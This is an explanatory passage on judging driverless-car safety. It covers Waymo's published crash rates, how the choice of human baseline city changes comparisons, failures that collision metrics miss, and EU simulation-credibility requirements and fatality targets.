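Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars have 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. It also reports 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists, a difference of 56. That implies about nine such crashes where human drivers would have had about 65.

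Crash rates from real roads are also hard to interpret, especially because the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found 2.4 injury crashes per million miles on Atlanta's freeways but only 0.7 on Phoenix's. A driverless car with a rate of 1.0 would be 58% below the human rate in Atlanta and 43% above it in Phoenix. Waymo therefore publishes separate results, with 95% intervals, for each city where it has driven enough.

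A driverless car with a good crash record can also have serious failures. It might enter a freeway section closed for construction, or drive around police officers who are holding back traffic, without hitting anything.

Neither failure would raise a collision rate, in simulation or on the road. A test could find such failures in advance only if it included closed lanes and police officers directing traffic, and penalised a car for ignoring them. A nine-second scene that only requires a car to reach a point without hitting anything could even reward it for driving through a closed lane.

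### Simulation as evidence for regulators

Regulators can accept simulation as part of a safety case, but they ask for much more than a benchmark score. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that it is credible. The assessment covers what the software can simulate, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and code are sound, how well trained its users are, and whether it suits the particular test.

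To check a simulated collision test, a manufacturer could drive the same car through the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator, and compare its path, braking and distance from other vehicles. Nocturne and BehaviorBench involve no real car, so they include no such comparison. Their simplified physics and replayed pedestrians may be good enough for ranking research policies, but a manufacturer seeking approval would have to justify them separately.

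The regulation also includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle met this target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 12 billion nine-second scenes. No recorded dataset is nearly that large, so a manufacturer that wanted to show this in simulation would have to generate most of the traffic and then show that dangerous situations occurred in it about as often as on real roads.
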